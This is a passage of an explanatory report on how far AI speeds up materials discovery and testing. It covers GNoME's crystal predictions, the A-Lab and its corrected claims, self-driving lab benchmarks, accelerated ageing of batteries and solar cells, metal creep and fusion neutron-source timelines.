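To predict whether a crystal can exist, researchers estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave. They then compare that energy with the energies of everything else the same atoms could form. If a mixture of other compounds would have less energy, the crystal tends to break up into them.

Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB, whose energy is 1,000 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. A researcher proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A, with an energy 500 meV per atom below that of the pure elements. If the energy of A₃B calculated with DFT is 520 meV per atom below that of the pure elements, it is 20 meV lower than the mixture's, so A₃B counts as stable. The lowest-energy compounds and mixtures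 form a boundary called the convex hull.

The result depends on which competing compounds the researcher knows about. If someone later finds A₂B at 800 meV below the elements, a mixture of A₂B and leftover A would be 600 meV below them. A₃B would then be 80 meV above the mixture and would no longer count as stable.

The large databases also describe crystals at absolute zero, with every element in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, similar metals often share positions at random. Heat favours this disorder because there are far more random arrangements than ordered ones. When two metals mix in equal numbers, disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per mixing atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C that is 76 meV. If the two metals make up half of the crystal's atoms, the average over all atoms is 38 meV, and the ordered version is stable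 at that temperature only if its energy is lower by more than that.

A stability calculation also doesn't show how to make a material. *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that no equation predicts whether chemists can make a given compound. The calculation leaves out price, as well as the defects, impurities and grain structure that affect how a real sample behaves. It can even make a useful material look unpromising. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange themselves.

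### GNoME's catalogue of crystals

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used AI to make such predictions on a very large scale. GNoME, their system at Google DeepMind, altered known crystals, for example by swapping one element for another, and used a neural network to estimate each variant's energy. The researchers checked the most promising variants with DFT and added the results to the network's training data. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network selected passed the DFT check, up from less than 6% at the start.

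GNoME predicted 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. When the researchers also compared these structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the method can identify crystals that exist, but it does not give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

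Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined part of the catalogue and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In one entry, TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, but the two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix at random, which would make the compound a variant of a known type of crystal. About 11% of the stable entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which few products could use.

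The two chemists also picked ten entries at random and found a closely related known structure for every one. Ten is a tiny sample, but the symmetry of the whole catalogue suggests the same problem. Its four most common symmetry types, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one of the 24 most common types among crystals that people have made does. Forcing similar elements into separate positions lowers the symmetry in this way.

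Computed structures look unusual even when no AI proposed them. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared five collections of these structures with the record of compounds that chemists have made. All five resembled that record less than a set of real compounds held back for testing did. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals, produced the closest collection. But an unfamiliar structure may still be possible to make, because chemists tend to search near what they already know.

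*Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) equates the growth of the catalogue to roughly 800 years of manual discovery. That comparison is misleading because most of the compounds in the catalogue have never been made.

### Finding a recipe

Chemists often make an oxide by grinding several powders together and baking them. The powders may first react to form an intermediate compound. If that compound is nearly as stable as the target oxide, little energy remains to drive the final reaction, which may then take days or stop.

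The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, automates this work (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). AI models trained on published recipes suggest ingredients and a temperature, and robots mix the powders, bake them and examine the product with X-rays. If less than half of the product is the target, another program looks for ingredients that avoid intermediate compounds that leave little energy to drive the last reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route that left 77 meV per atom instead of 8, and the yield rose by about 70%.

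In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and, by the corrected count, made 36 of 57 target compounds. Recipes modeled on published ones produced 30 of the 36. Slow reactions were the main obstacle, affecting 11 of the 17 targets that failed. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them more strongly. The robots could not yet perform this step, so better equipment could have prevented those two failures.

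### Confirming what came out of the furnace

In the original version of their paper, the A-Lab researchers claimed to have made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Chemists outside the project soon disputed this, largely because of how the lab had identified its products. The lab used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with the patterns expected from candidate structures, but different structures can produce almost the same peaks.

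Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) rechecked the A-Lab's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In their view, about two thirds were known compounds in which elements share crystal positions at random, while the A-Lab had predicted ordered versions. They also judged that automated analysis of X-ray diffraction patterns is not yet reliable.

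In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data. The corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. It remains good evidence that robots can make many compounds without exact recipes for them, but it no longer supports the claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new ones.

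Better software would help with some of these identifications, but others need a different measurement. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) made two alloys in which iron and cobalt might either alternate regularly or mix at random. The two elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the peaks revealing regular order would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity, and the team could not tell which arrangement either alloy had. Neutron measurements distinguish iron from cobalt much better, but they require a reactor or an accelerator, where researchers often have to wait for a slot.

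### Which predicted materials exist

Di Gianluca and colleagues ran one of the strictest tests of database predictions so far. They used an electric arc to melt together the elements of each of 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed either the predicted structure or a slightly less stable arrangement of the same atoms. Most of the others became disordered or separated into several compounds. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, and by the team's strictest count another three were entirely new.

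All three new compounds contain platinum, and two of them are about 90% platinum by weight. They would have to be very useful to justify the cost.

Other tests have produced very different results. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used a model that estimates whether chemists can make a compound, and obtained 7 of 16 targets in three days of laboratory work. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of the seven had already appeared in the literature. They also cite the last two tests in this table:

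| Test | Attempted | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | no longer claimed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | at most 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| One family of compounds with 18 outer electrons | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The most successful team searched a family of compounds that chemists understand well and did its own calculations for the competing compounds. Public databases are less dependable. Of the 31 compounds in Di Gianluca and colleagues' test that appeared in more than one, 14 were listed as stable in one database and unstable in another.

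Better selection could prevent many of these failed attempts. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder, were listed as stable in one database and passed a computational check of how their atoms vibrate. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this combination of criteria after seeing the results, so it will probably work less well on new compounds, but applying it takes very little computing. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites an estimate that scientists have made only about 2% of more than 50,000 hypothetical compounds, which leaves many to screen.

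Researchers have also tested the properties of a few AI-proposed materials. Microsoft's researchers used MatterGen to propose crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Their partners in China made one of these, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals. The result was fairly close to the target, but Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971.

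In 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that AI and simulation had narrowed 32 million candidates for a battery electrolyte to 18. They had a working test battery about nine months after starting. Its electrolyte combines two known types of chloride, one containing lithium and the other sodium.

No company appears to sell a product based on any of these predicted crystals. An AI-designed material can reach users sooner when it is a new mixture of familiar ingredients. In 2025, Meta reported pouring concrete made from an AI-designed recipe at a data centre site in Minnesota. Suppliers already produced the ingredients, and builders already had trucks to mix them and standard tests for the concrete.

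A new crystal needs more measurements because its calculated properties usually describe a perfect crystal. For example, GNoME's catalogue contains 528 promising lithium conductors. In a battery, each would normally be a pressed block of small grains, and lithium might move easily within a grain but slowly from one to the next. Researchers therefore have to make and measure several samples with different grain structures. Measuring conductivity takes hours at most, but ageing tests can take years.

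### How a self-driving laboratory chooses its next experiment

Once researchers have a material that works, they usually try to improve it by changing its composition or how they make it. Self-driving laboratories are well suited to this. After a few experiments, a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, predicts the result of every untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is greater for recipes that differ more from those the laboratory has already tested.

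The software then needs a rule for choosing the next recipe. A common one, the upper confidence bound, gives each recipe the score

score = m + k × s

where m is the predicted result, s is the uncertainty and k determines how much the rule favours uncertain recipes. Suppose the laboratory wants the highest possible conductivity, in arbitrary units:

| Recipe | Prediction m | Uncertainty s | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 2 |
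|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the best so far | 80 | 2 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| B, a moderate change | 75 | 8 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| C, very different | 55 | 20 | 55 | 75 | 95 |

With k at 0, the software exploits existing data and picks A. With k at 1, it picks B. With k at 2, it explores and picks C, which will probably be worse than A but could be much better. The robots make the chosen recipe, and the software updates the model with the result and calculates new scores. Another popular rule, expected improvement, picks the recipe with the largest predicted average gain over the best result so far, counting any worse result as a gain of zero.

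Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 33 measurements of how many experiments self-driving laboratories save. Each measurement, called an acceleration factor, is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher when the laboratory could vary more things at once. Most of the reference methods chose recipes at random or from an evenly spaced grid.

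For example, a random search needs 69 experiments for a 50% chance of finding a recipe among the best 1%, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With an acceleration factor of 6, a self-driving laboratory would need about 12.

Only seven of the 33 measurements come from comparisons in which researchers ran new physical experiments for both methods. The rest use old data or simulations. The seven have a higher median, 18, so the old data and simulations probably don't inflate the results. A more serious problem is that random search is easy to beat. In a test based on existing chemical data, 50 expert chemists did better than the software over the first five experiments, but the software overtook their average by the fifteenth. In a simulated search for the best temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials, compared with ten for the software.

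The published results may also be unrepresentative. The reviewers found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% tried to measure performance, and teams with disappointing results had less reason to do so.

### How furnace time sets the pace

The acceleration factor is based on the number of experiments, but the length of a project depends more on how many rounds it needs and how long each one takes. The A-Lab has four furnaces that each hold up to eight samples, so it can bake up to 32 at a time. Each furnace takes about 2.3 hours to reach 300°C and another 0.8 hours to reach, for example, 1,000°C, where it stays for four hours. If cooling takes nine hours, the samples come out about 16 hours after heating begins.

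An X-ray scan takes eight minutes, so one machine needs about 4.3 hours for all 32 samples. If preparing the next batch takes another 3.6 hours, a round lasts 24 hours. This reasonably approximates the real laboratory, which averaged about 21 recipes a day, or two thirds of a full load.

| Arrangement | Length of a round | Rounds per week | Samples per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take a day to plan the next round | 48 hours | 3.5 | 112 |
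| AI plans it immediately | 24 hours | 7 | 224 |
| AI, with twice as many furnaces, robots and X-ray machines | 24 hours | 7 | 448 |
| AI, with a week at full temperature instead of four hours | 188 hours | 0.9 | 29 |

Using AI for the planning that used to take a day doubles the pace, but an even faster AI would not increase it further. More equipment increases the number of samples per round but does not shorten the round.

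Running fewer experiments can take longer, as in the agronomist's search for the saltiest water a variety can tolerate. A random search of 60 experiments fits into two furnace loads and takes two days. With an acceleration factor of 6, a self-driving laboratory needs ten experiments, but it takes ten days if it waits for each result before choosing the next recipe.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A powder that needs four hours in the furnace still needs four hours when a robot loads it, so most of the gain probably comes from running many samples in parallel and working through the night. The robots still stop when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student may have to fix the problem from bed. Michael Witherell, director of Lawrence Berkeley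 National Laboratory, which helps run the A-Lab, has the more modest goal of using AI to double the pace of science.

*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) suggests that combining generative models with autonomous laboratories could greatly speed up the testing of predictions. The largest gains would probably come from shortening the furnace step as well. Arc melting does this for many metals, taking only 15 to 30 seconds per melt. However, rapid cooling can lock the atoms into a disordered arrangement, so Di Gianluca and colleagues kept some samples at 1,000°C for a week to let the atoms settle.

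Two of these samples, Hf₂MoIr and Sc₃Pd₂Cu, still lacked the predicted order afterwards. The ordered form may exist only at lower temperatures, where atoms move more slowly and could need much longer than a week to arrange themselves. With a better theory, the team could tell whether to keep trying, but the atoms would not move any faster at a given temperature.

### From grams to tonnes

The A-Lab makes several grams of each material. A factory that makes 500 tonnes of battery powder a year produces 100 million times the mass of a five-gram sample. Szymanski and colleagues worked with powders partly because powders suit manufacturing, but a recipe for a small crucible rarely works unchanged in a factory.

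Suppose a manufacturer bakes 100 times as much powder in a container of the same shape. The container is 4.6 times as wide, and the middle takes about 22 times as long to warm up, because the time heat takes to spread grows with the square of the distance. The powder at the edge may spoil before the centre has reacted. Manufacturers can spread the powder in thin layers or pass it through a long kiln, but this changes the airflow and the heating rate, so they have to adjust the recipe again. They also have to test whether the recipe works with cheaper, less pure ingredients.

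AI can simulate a kiln, read its sensors and suggest better settings, which might let a company go straight from a small pilot plant to a factory instead of building another plant in between. If the intermediate plant would take 18 months to design, build and run, skipping it saves that time. The company still has to build the factory, and customers usually want to test material from its production line before they place large orders.

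### From discovery to market

When the US government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that a new class of materials typically took 10 to 20 years to get from initial research to first use. The initiative aimed to halve that time with better computation and shared data. Individual materials have varied more widely:

| Material and use | Discovery of the use | First commercial product | Approximate time |
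|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium–iron–boron in magnets | 1982 | 1985 | 3 years |
| Lithium iron phosphate in batteries | 1996 | 2006 | 10 years |
| Lithium cobalt oxide in batteries | 1980 | 1991 | 11 years |
| Perovskites in solar panels (on top of silicon) | 2009 | 2024 | 15 years |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide in superconducting wire | 1987 | 2006 | 19 years |

The neodymium magnet reached the market quickly largely because manufacturers could press and bake it much like the samarium–cobalt magnets they already made. The superconductor took much longer because it is a brittle ceramic, and companies had to learn to coat kilometres of metal tape with well-aligned crystals. Better prediction of stable compounds would have done little to shorten that work.

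Chemists had made lithium cobalt oxide years before anyone discovered its use in batteries, and the same was true of the first perovskite used in solar cells. This fits Cheetham and Seshadri's conclusion, drawn from earlier research, that most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring known compounds. AI that finds a new use for a compound with an established recipe could therefore save more time than AI that proposes a new one.

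Computation helped some projects before the recent advances in AI. The American company QuesTek designed a steel for aircraft landing gear, Ferrium S53, largely with computer models. The steel first flew in 2010, about a decade after the project began, which is at the short end of the usual range. One example is not enough to tell how much time the models saved, especially since the steel could be made with existing equipment.

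The best-known evidence that AI speeds up industrial materials research is no longer credible. "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have studied more than 1,000 scientists at a large company. It reported that those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper's figures therefore don't show whether AI helps.

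Self-driving laboratories reduce the number of experiments needed, but this can have little effect on the total time to market. Suppose a material takes 15 years to reach the market and researchers spend one of those years improving the recipe. If AI makes that year's work six times faster, the material reaches the market ten months earlier. By Amdahl's law, that is an overall speed-up of only 1.06 times.

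If AI halved the usual 10 to 20 years from discovery to market, a material first proposed with AI in 2023 would reach the market between 2028 and 2033. The lack of products in 2026 is therefore not yet evidence against AI, but there is also no good evidence that AI has already shortened that time.

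## Tests that must wait for wear to show

Makers of solar panels cannot wait 25 years to see whether a new design lasts that long. Satellite builders, likewise, may have only eight months to test parts that must work in orbit for 10 or 15 years, according to Escobar and Meeker's *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2006).

Testing more units does not shorten the wait for wear to show. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 panels for nine days, it collects about 25 panel-years of experience. That can reveal defects that appear at random, but a contact that takes ten years to corrode will look fine in every panel, because each has run for only nine days.

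### How an accelerated ageing test works

An accelerated ageing test produces wear faster than normal use does. The simplest way is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing that lasts about 12 years at eight loads a week but wears out in roughly ten months at 112 loads a week. This works only if the faster pace does no extra damage, so a toaster, for example, has to cool down between uses.

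Products that rarely rest need harsher conditions instead, and engineers most often choose heat. Reactions run faster at higher temperatures because more molecules have enough energy to react. The chemist Svante Arrhenius described the relationship in the late 1800s. If a product ages through a single reaction, heating it speeds up the ageing by the factor

AF = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

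Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier that molecules must overcome to react. Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV and a product meant for use at 25°C (298.15 K) is tested at 85°C (358.15 K), Ea/k is about 8,123 and the difference in brackets is 0.000562. Multiplying them gives 4.56, and e to that power is about 96, so a test of 95 days stands in for 25 years of use.

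The result is very sensitive to the activation energy:

| Activation energy | Speed-up at 85°C | Normal use that 95 days represent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 26 times | 7 years |
| 0.6 eV | 50 times | 13 years |
| 0.7 eV | 96 times | 25 years |
| 0.8 eV | 184 times | 48 years |

Engineers estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. Escobar and Meeker describe a company that wanted to know whether an electronic device would last up to 30,000 hours at 10°C. At 80°C, 14 of 15 units failed during the test, compared with 9 of 20 at 60°C and 10 of 100 at 40°C. None of the 30 units at 10°C failed, so the estimate for normal use came almost entirely from the hotter units. Better statistics can improve estimates from such data, but the coolest tests, which are the most relevant, also take the longest.

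### When heat gives the wrong answer

Testing at high temperatures can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. A glue that softens at 70°C will fail in an 85°C chamber, even if the product never gets that hot in service. The manufacturer may then spend money on a problem that customers would never have had, and Escobar and Meeker cite a case where this happened.

Heat tests are more dangerous when heat barely speeds up the process that matters. Suppose the product in the example also ages through a second reaction, with an activation energy of only 0.3 eV, which ruins it after ten years at 25°C. Heating to 85°C speeds this reaction up about seven times, so 95 days in the chamber cause less than two years of this damage. The product would pass a test meant to simulate 25 years of use, but fail after ten. The test would have to run for about 17 months to reveal the problem.

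Sunlight, moisture and daily temperature swings also cause wear, sometimes in combination. The international standard for solar panels, IEC 61215, includes tests of 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% humidity, and 200 temperature cycles between −40°C and 85°C. In the early 2010s, many panels with a protective polyamide sheet on the back passed these tests, but the sheets began to crack after about five years outdoors. Researchers later reproduced the cracks by combining light, heat, moisture and mechanical stress in one chamber. AI might help find such combinations sooner, for instance by comparing the chemistry of a new plastic with old failure reports.

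### Batteries age even when nobody uses them

Lithium-ion batteries wear out through charging and discharging, and through side reactions that continue while they sit idle. IEC 62660-1, a standard for electric-car cells, covers both cycling and storage. Researchers usually count the cycles until a battery's capacity falls to 80% of its nominal value, which can take months or years, according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025).

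At eight cycles a day, a laboratory can put a battery through 1,000 charge cycles in about four months. A driver who uses one full cycle every three days would take about eight years to do the same. But the laboratory battery has had only four months of the ageing that occurs even when a battery is idle. Storing cells at 45°C instead of 25°C speeds up this ageing about 3.4 times if the activation energy is 0.5 eV, so reproducing ten years of it still takes almost three years. At much higher temperatures, other reactions start to break down the electrolyte.

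Tests at high temperatures can also mislead engineers about how long cells last in cold weather. Thomas Waldmann and colleagues (2014) cycled cells at temperatures from −20°C to 70°C and found that they aged most slowly at around 25°C. Colder cells wear out sooner because charging deposits metallic lithium on the negative electrode. An engineer who tested only warm cells would wrongly predict that cold ones last longest.

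### Predicting battery life from the first cycles

Machine learning can shorten these tests by detecting wear earlier. In 2019, Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues published a study of 124 commercial battery cells that they had fast-charged in 72 ways. The cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their model compared the discharge curves of cycles 10 and 100 and predicted lifetimes with an average error of 9.1%, although most cells had not yet lost noticeable capacity. A simpler version used only the first five cycles to sort cells into short-lived and long-lived groups, with an error rate of 4.9%.

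In 2020, Attia and colleagues used this method to search 224 ways of charging a battery in ten minutes. Software used the predicted lifetimes to choose which to test next, and the search took 16 days instead of more than 500, making it about 31 times faster. Early prediction probably accounts for a factor of ten, since 100 cycles take about a tenth as long as a typical full lifetime of 1,000. Choosing the tests well would account for the remaining factor of three.

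Both studies used one commercial type of cell, so each model could learn from complete lifetimes of nearly identical batteries. *PBT* notes that researchers often design a model's inputs by hand for one chemistry, and these inputs may not suit another. It instead trains a neural network on many collections of battery tests and reuses the patterns they share. *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (2026) warns that many methods remain unproven outside the operating conditions in their training data.

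The best evidence that predictions can carry over to different batteries comes from *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025). Its model was trained on public data from small cylindrical cells and then predicted the average cycle life of large flat cells with different materials and designs. The error was 7.2%, with data from only the first 50 cycles of 51% of the prototypes. However, all the cells were lithium-ion and were tested in a laboratory.

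In *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), predictions improved as the model received data from 5, 10 and then 20 early cycles. The "knee" is the point at which a battery that has been losing capacity slowly starts to lose it quickly. If the cause of the knee leaves no trace in the early cycles, no model can predict the knee from those cycles alone.

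Work on other kinds of batteries is at an earlier stage. *Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) studies iron–chromium flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. After nine cycles, its model predicted later charging curves with an error of about 0.7% in voltage and current. But a battery's voltage stays within a narrow range for most of its life, so predicting voltage closely does not guarantee an accurate prediction of lifetime.

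Everyday driving also differs from laboratory cycling. Alexis Geslin and colleagues at Stanford (2024) tested 92 commercial cells for two years. Cells discharged in the uneven pattern of real driving lasted up to 38% longer than cells discharged at a constant rate with the same average current. A model that perfectly predicts lifetimes under constant discharge could therefore still underestimate how long a battery will last in a car.

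### Perovskite solar cells outdoors

Perovskite solar cells are much harder to certify than silicon ones because moisture, heat and even light can damage them, and they have a much shorter record outdoors. In 2020 researchers agreed on a set of test procedures, the ISOS protocols, which add to the silicon industry's tests by also testing cells under constant light, alternating light and dark, and outdoor conditions.

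*Artificial Intelligence for Instability in Inorganic Perovskites* (2026) describes a test in which Xiaoming Zhao and colleagues kept sealed cells under constant light at up to 110°C. The cells took about 2,100 hours to lose a fifth of their efficiency at 110°C, and the team predicted roughly 51,000 hours at 35°C. By that prediction, the cells degrade 24 times faster at 110°C than at 35°C, which corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.43 eV. In a place that gets the equivalent of 1,700 hours of full sun a year, 51,000 hours would be 30 years of sunlight.

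The cells were lit continuously, however, and some perovskite cells degrade faster when light and darkness alternate. Rain, frost or leaking seals could also make a panel fail before its perovskite does. The review criticises the field for treating lifetimes as comparable when different processes caused the failures, and for sometimes presenting the best cell as typical of its batch. AI trained on such results would learn from a biased sample.

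Outdoor tests avoid many of these problems but take years. Researchers in Berlin who followed perovskite cells for four years found large differences between summer and winter, so anyone running a six-month trial could mistake a change of season for wear. Running trials in several climates at once would test cells under a useful range of conditions, but the trials would still take years.

### Creep in hot metal

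Creep is the slow stretching of a material under a steady load. In metals it matters mainly at high temperatures, where atoms can move more easily. Engineers often design steam pipes for 100,000 to 200,000 hours of operation, or about 11 to 23 years. In a standard test such as ISO 204, a technician heats a metal bar, applies a constant load and records how the bar stretches until it breaks.

To predict long lifetimes from short tests, engineers often use the Larson–Miller parameter:

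P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to failure in hours, and C is a constant, usually around 20. Under a given load, the metal should break at the same value of P at any temperature. If a bar breaks after 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 650°C, P is about 21,230. The formula then predicts a life of about 108,000 hours (about 12 years) at 575°C, so the six-week test could replace one lasting 12 years.

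Predictions from shorter tests fail if the metal's structure changes over time. Tiny particles strengthen the chromium steels in modern power stations by blocking the movement of defects, but over many years some of these particles dissolve and larger ones, which strengthen the steel less, replace them. For a steel called P92, early estimates put the stress it could bear for 100,000 hours at 600°C at about 130 megapascals. Longer tests lowered the estimate to about 113 megapascals.

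European guidelines advise against predicting creep lifetimes more than three times as long as the longest test. By that rule, predicting a 100,000-hour lifetime requires almost four years of testing. Approval can take longer. A team led by Idaho National Laboratory spent about 12 years getting the nickel alloy Alloy 617 into the American code for high-temperature reactors. AI could search old creep records for steels with similar particles and flag that a change is likely, but this would help less with an alloy unlike any on record.

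### Radiation damage and the yearly dose

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons knock atoms out of their places in a metal's crystal structure. Researchers measure the damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has been displaced. NEUP's *Saving Time and Money* (2024), from a US government programme for university research, reports that structural parts of a sodium-cooled fast reactor must survive up to 200 dpa.

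The number of neutrons that hit a sample each year limits how fast its radiation dose builds up. *Intermediate energy proton irradiation* (Jepeal, Snead and Hartwig, 2020) gives rates of about 5 displacements per atom (dpa) a year in ordinary test reactors and 20 in fast reactors, whose neutrons carry more energy. Reaching 200 dpa would therefore take about 40 years in an ordinary test reactor and 10 in a fast one. The samples also become so radioactive that researchers may have to wait months or years before examining them.

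Beams of ions, or charged atoms, are much quicker. GAIN (2022), a US programme for nuclear innovation, gives rates of about 1 dpa a day with protons and 100 with ions of the metal being studied. In *Ion Beams Speed Qualification for Nuclear Materials*, Murray explains that a University of Michigan team compensates for this speed by heating the metal above normal reactor temperatures. Without the extra heat, which helps defects move and gather, the displaced atoms would fall back into place before larger defects could form. The team also injects helium, which neutrons would create inside the metal in a reactor.

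According to the University of Michigan's *Nuclear reactor reliability*, the team used this approach to reproduce the damage in a duct that had spent seven years in a reactor. But most ion beams penetrate only a few micrometres or less, so the damaged layer is too thin for normal stretching and breaking tests. Jepeal and colleagues propose using higher-energy protons, which can damage sheets 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres thick. In a nickel alloy, these protons caused about the same hardening as a reactor.

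| Radiation source | Typical dose rate | Time to reach 200 dpa | Thickness of damaged metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test reactor | 5 dpa a year | 40 years | Whole sample |
| Fast test reactor | 20 dpa a year | 10 years | Whole sample |
| High-energy protons | 0.1–1 dpa a day | 7 months to 5.5 years | 0.1–0.3 mm |
| Ions of the same metal | 100 dpa a day | 2 days | Micrometres or less |

Fusion adds a further problem because its neutrons carry much more energy than fission neutrons and produce more helium in steel. *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (2013) calculates that the part of a fusion plant closest to the plasma would gain up to 140 helium atoms per million iron atoms per year at full power. Helium changes how steel fractures at around 400 atoms per million, a level the metal would reach in under three years at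 that rate. A fission test reactor can displace as many atoms in the steel, but it doesn't produce a comparable amount of helium.

### The wait for a fusion neutron source

IFMIF-DONES, under construction near Granada in Spain, should provide the missing kind of test. Its accelerator will fire deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) at a curtain of liquid lithium, producing neutrons similar to those in a fusion plant. Ibarra, Cara and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the DONES Experimental Programme*, expect it to deliver 50 dpa in less than three years at full power, but only in a volume of 0.1 litres, so researchers will have to use miniature samples. A possible upgrade from 5 to 10 megawatts of beam power should roughly double the dose rate, so the pace of testing depends partly on money and engineering.

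Europe has waited a long time for such data. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials* (2014) described proposals for smaller neutron sources that would have provided results at 30 dpa by 2025, but nobody built one. The construction phase of IFMIF-DONES formally began in March 2023. Builders started work on the main building in August 2026, according to Europa Press's *DONES actualiza el acceso a nuevos observadores al proyecto de materiales*.

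The building should be ready for its final components at the end of 2029, according to Europa Press' *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras*. Ibarra and colleagues schedule commissioning to start that year, which leaves little room for delay, and regular operation to start in 2034. The first samples with 50 dpa would be ready in about 2037 at the earliest, and later if the accelerator often stops for maintenance. The EU wants the framework for its first fusion power plants in place by 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026).

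AI could choose the samples, help run the accelerator and combine its results with those from ion beams. It could also improve simulations of how damage develops, which might reduce the number of alloys that need the full dose. But researchers need to check those simulations against metal that has received both the displacements and the helium.

Another way to save time is to require less evidence. IFMIF was originally planned to test materials to about 150 dpa, a full lifetime, but *FAFNIR* (2014) argues that this was no longer the main need. *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source for Fusion Materials* (2014) describes a plan for DEMO, a European demonstration plant, in which operators would replace the parts facing the plasma after 20 dpa. At the dose rate Ibarra and colleagues expect, a sample would need about nine years at full power to reach 150 dpa and a little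 over one year to reach 20. In return for the shorter test, operators would have to replace these parts about every four years.

### Deploying before the lifetime is known

Companies can also put a product into use and learn its lifetime from the units in service. This is safest when some units age ahead of the rest. American aviation rules let a manufacturer certify an aircraft before it has finished fatigue-testing a full airframe. Until the test ends, no aircraft of that type may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. Operators of nuclear power stations similarly place samples of the reactor vessel's steel closer to the core than the vessel wall is, so that the samples become brittle before the wall does.

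For electric car batteries, officials rely more on monitoring. Under a 2022 United Nations regulation, batteries should keep at least 80% of their original usable energy for five years or 100,000 kilometres, and 70% for eight years or 160,000 kilometres. Officials check this with readings from cars on the road.

Whether the risk of selling a product before its lifetime test ends is acceptable depends mostly on what a failure costs. If a battery would save its owner €100 a year and the test takes three years, waiting for the test costs €300 per battery. If an early failure only means a €500 replacement, selling the battery at once is better on average as long as the chance of early failure is below 60%. If a failure could start a fire that does €50,000 of damage, the chance has to be below 0.6%. To show that with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 500 complete battery lifetimes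 without a fire.

The calculation treats each battery separately, but a design flaw affects all of them. If a company sells 1,000 batteries in its first year and doubles its sales every year, it will have sold 31,000 by the end of the fifth. A flaw that takes five years to appear would then be in all 31,000. Slower growth would limit the damage, and so would replaceable parts and designs that fail gradually instead of suddenly. AI could help by spotting small changes in the oldest batteries. If it found the flaw after two years instead of five, only 3,000 batteries would have it.

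## Energy: building plants, grids and production lines

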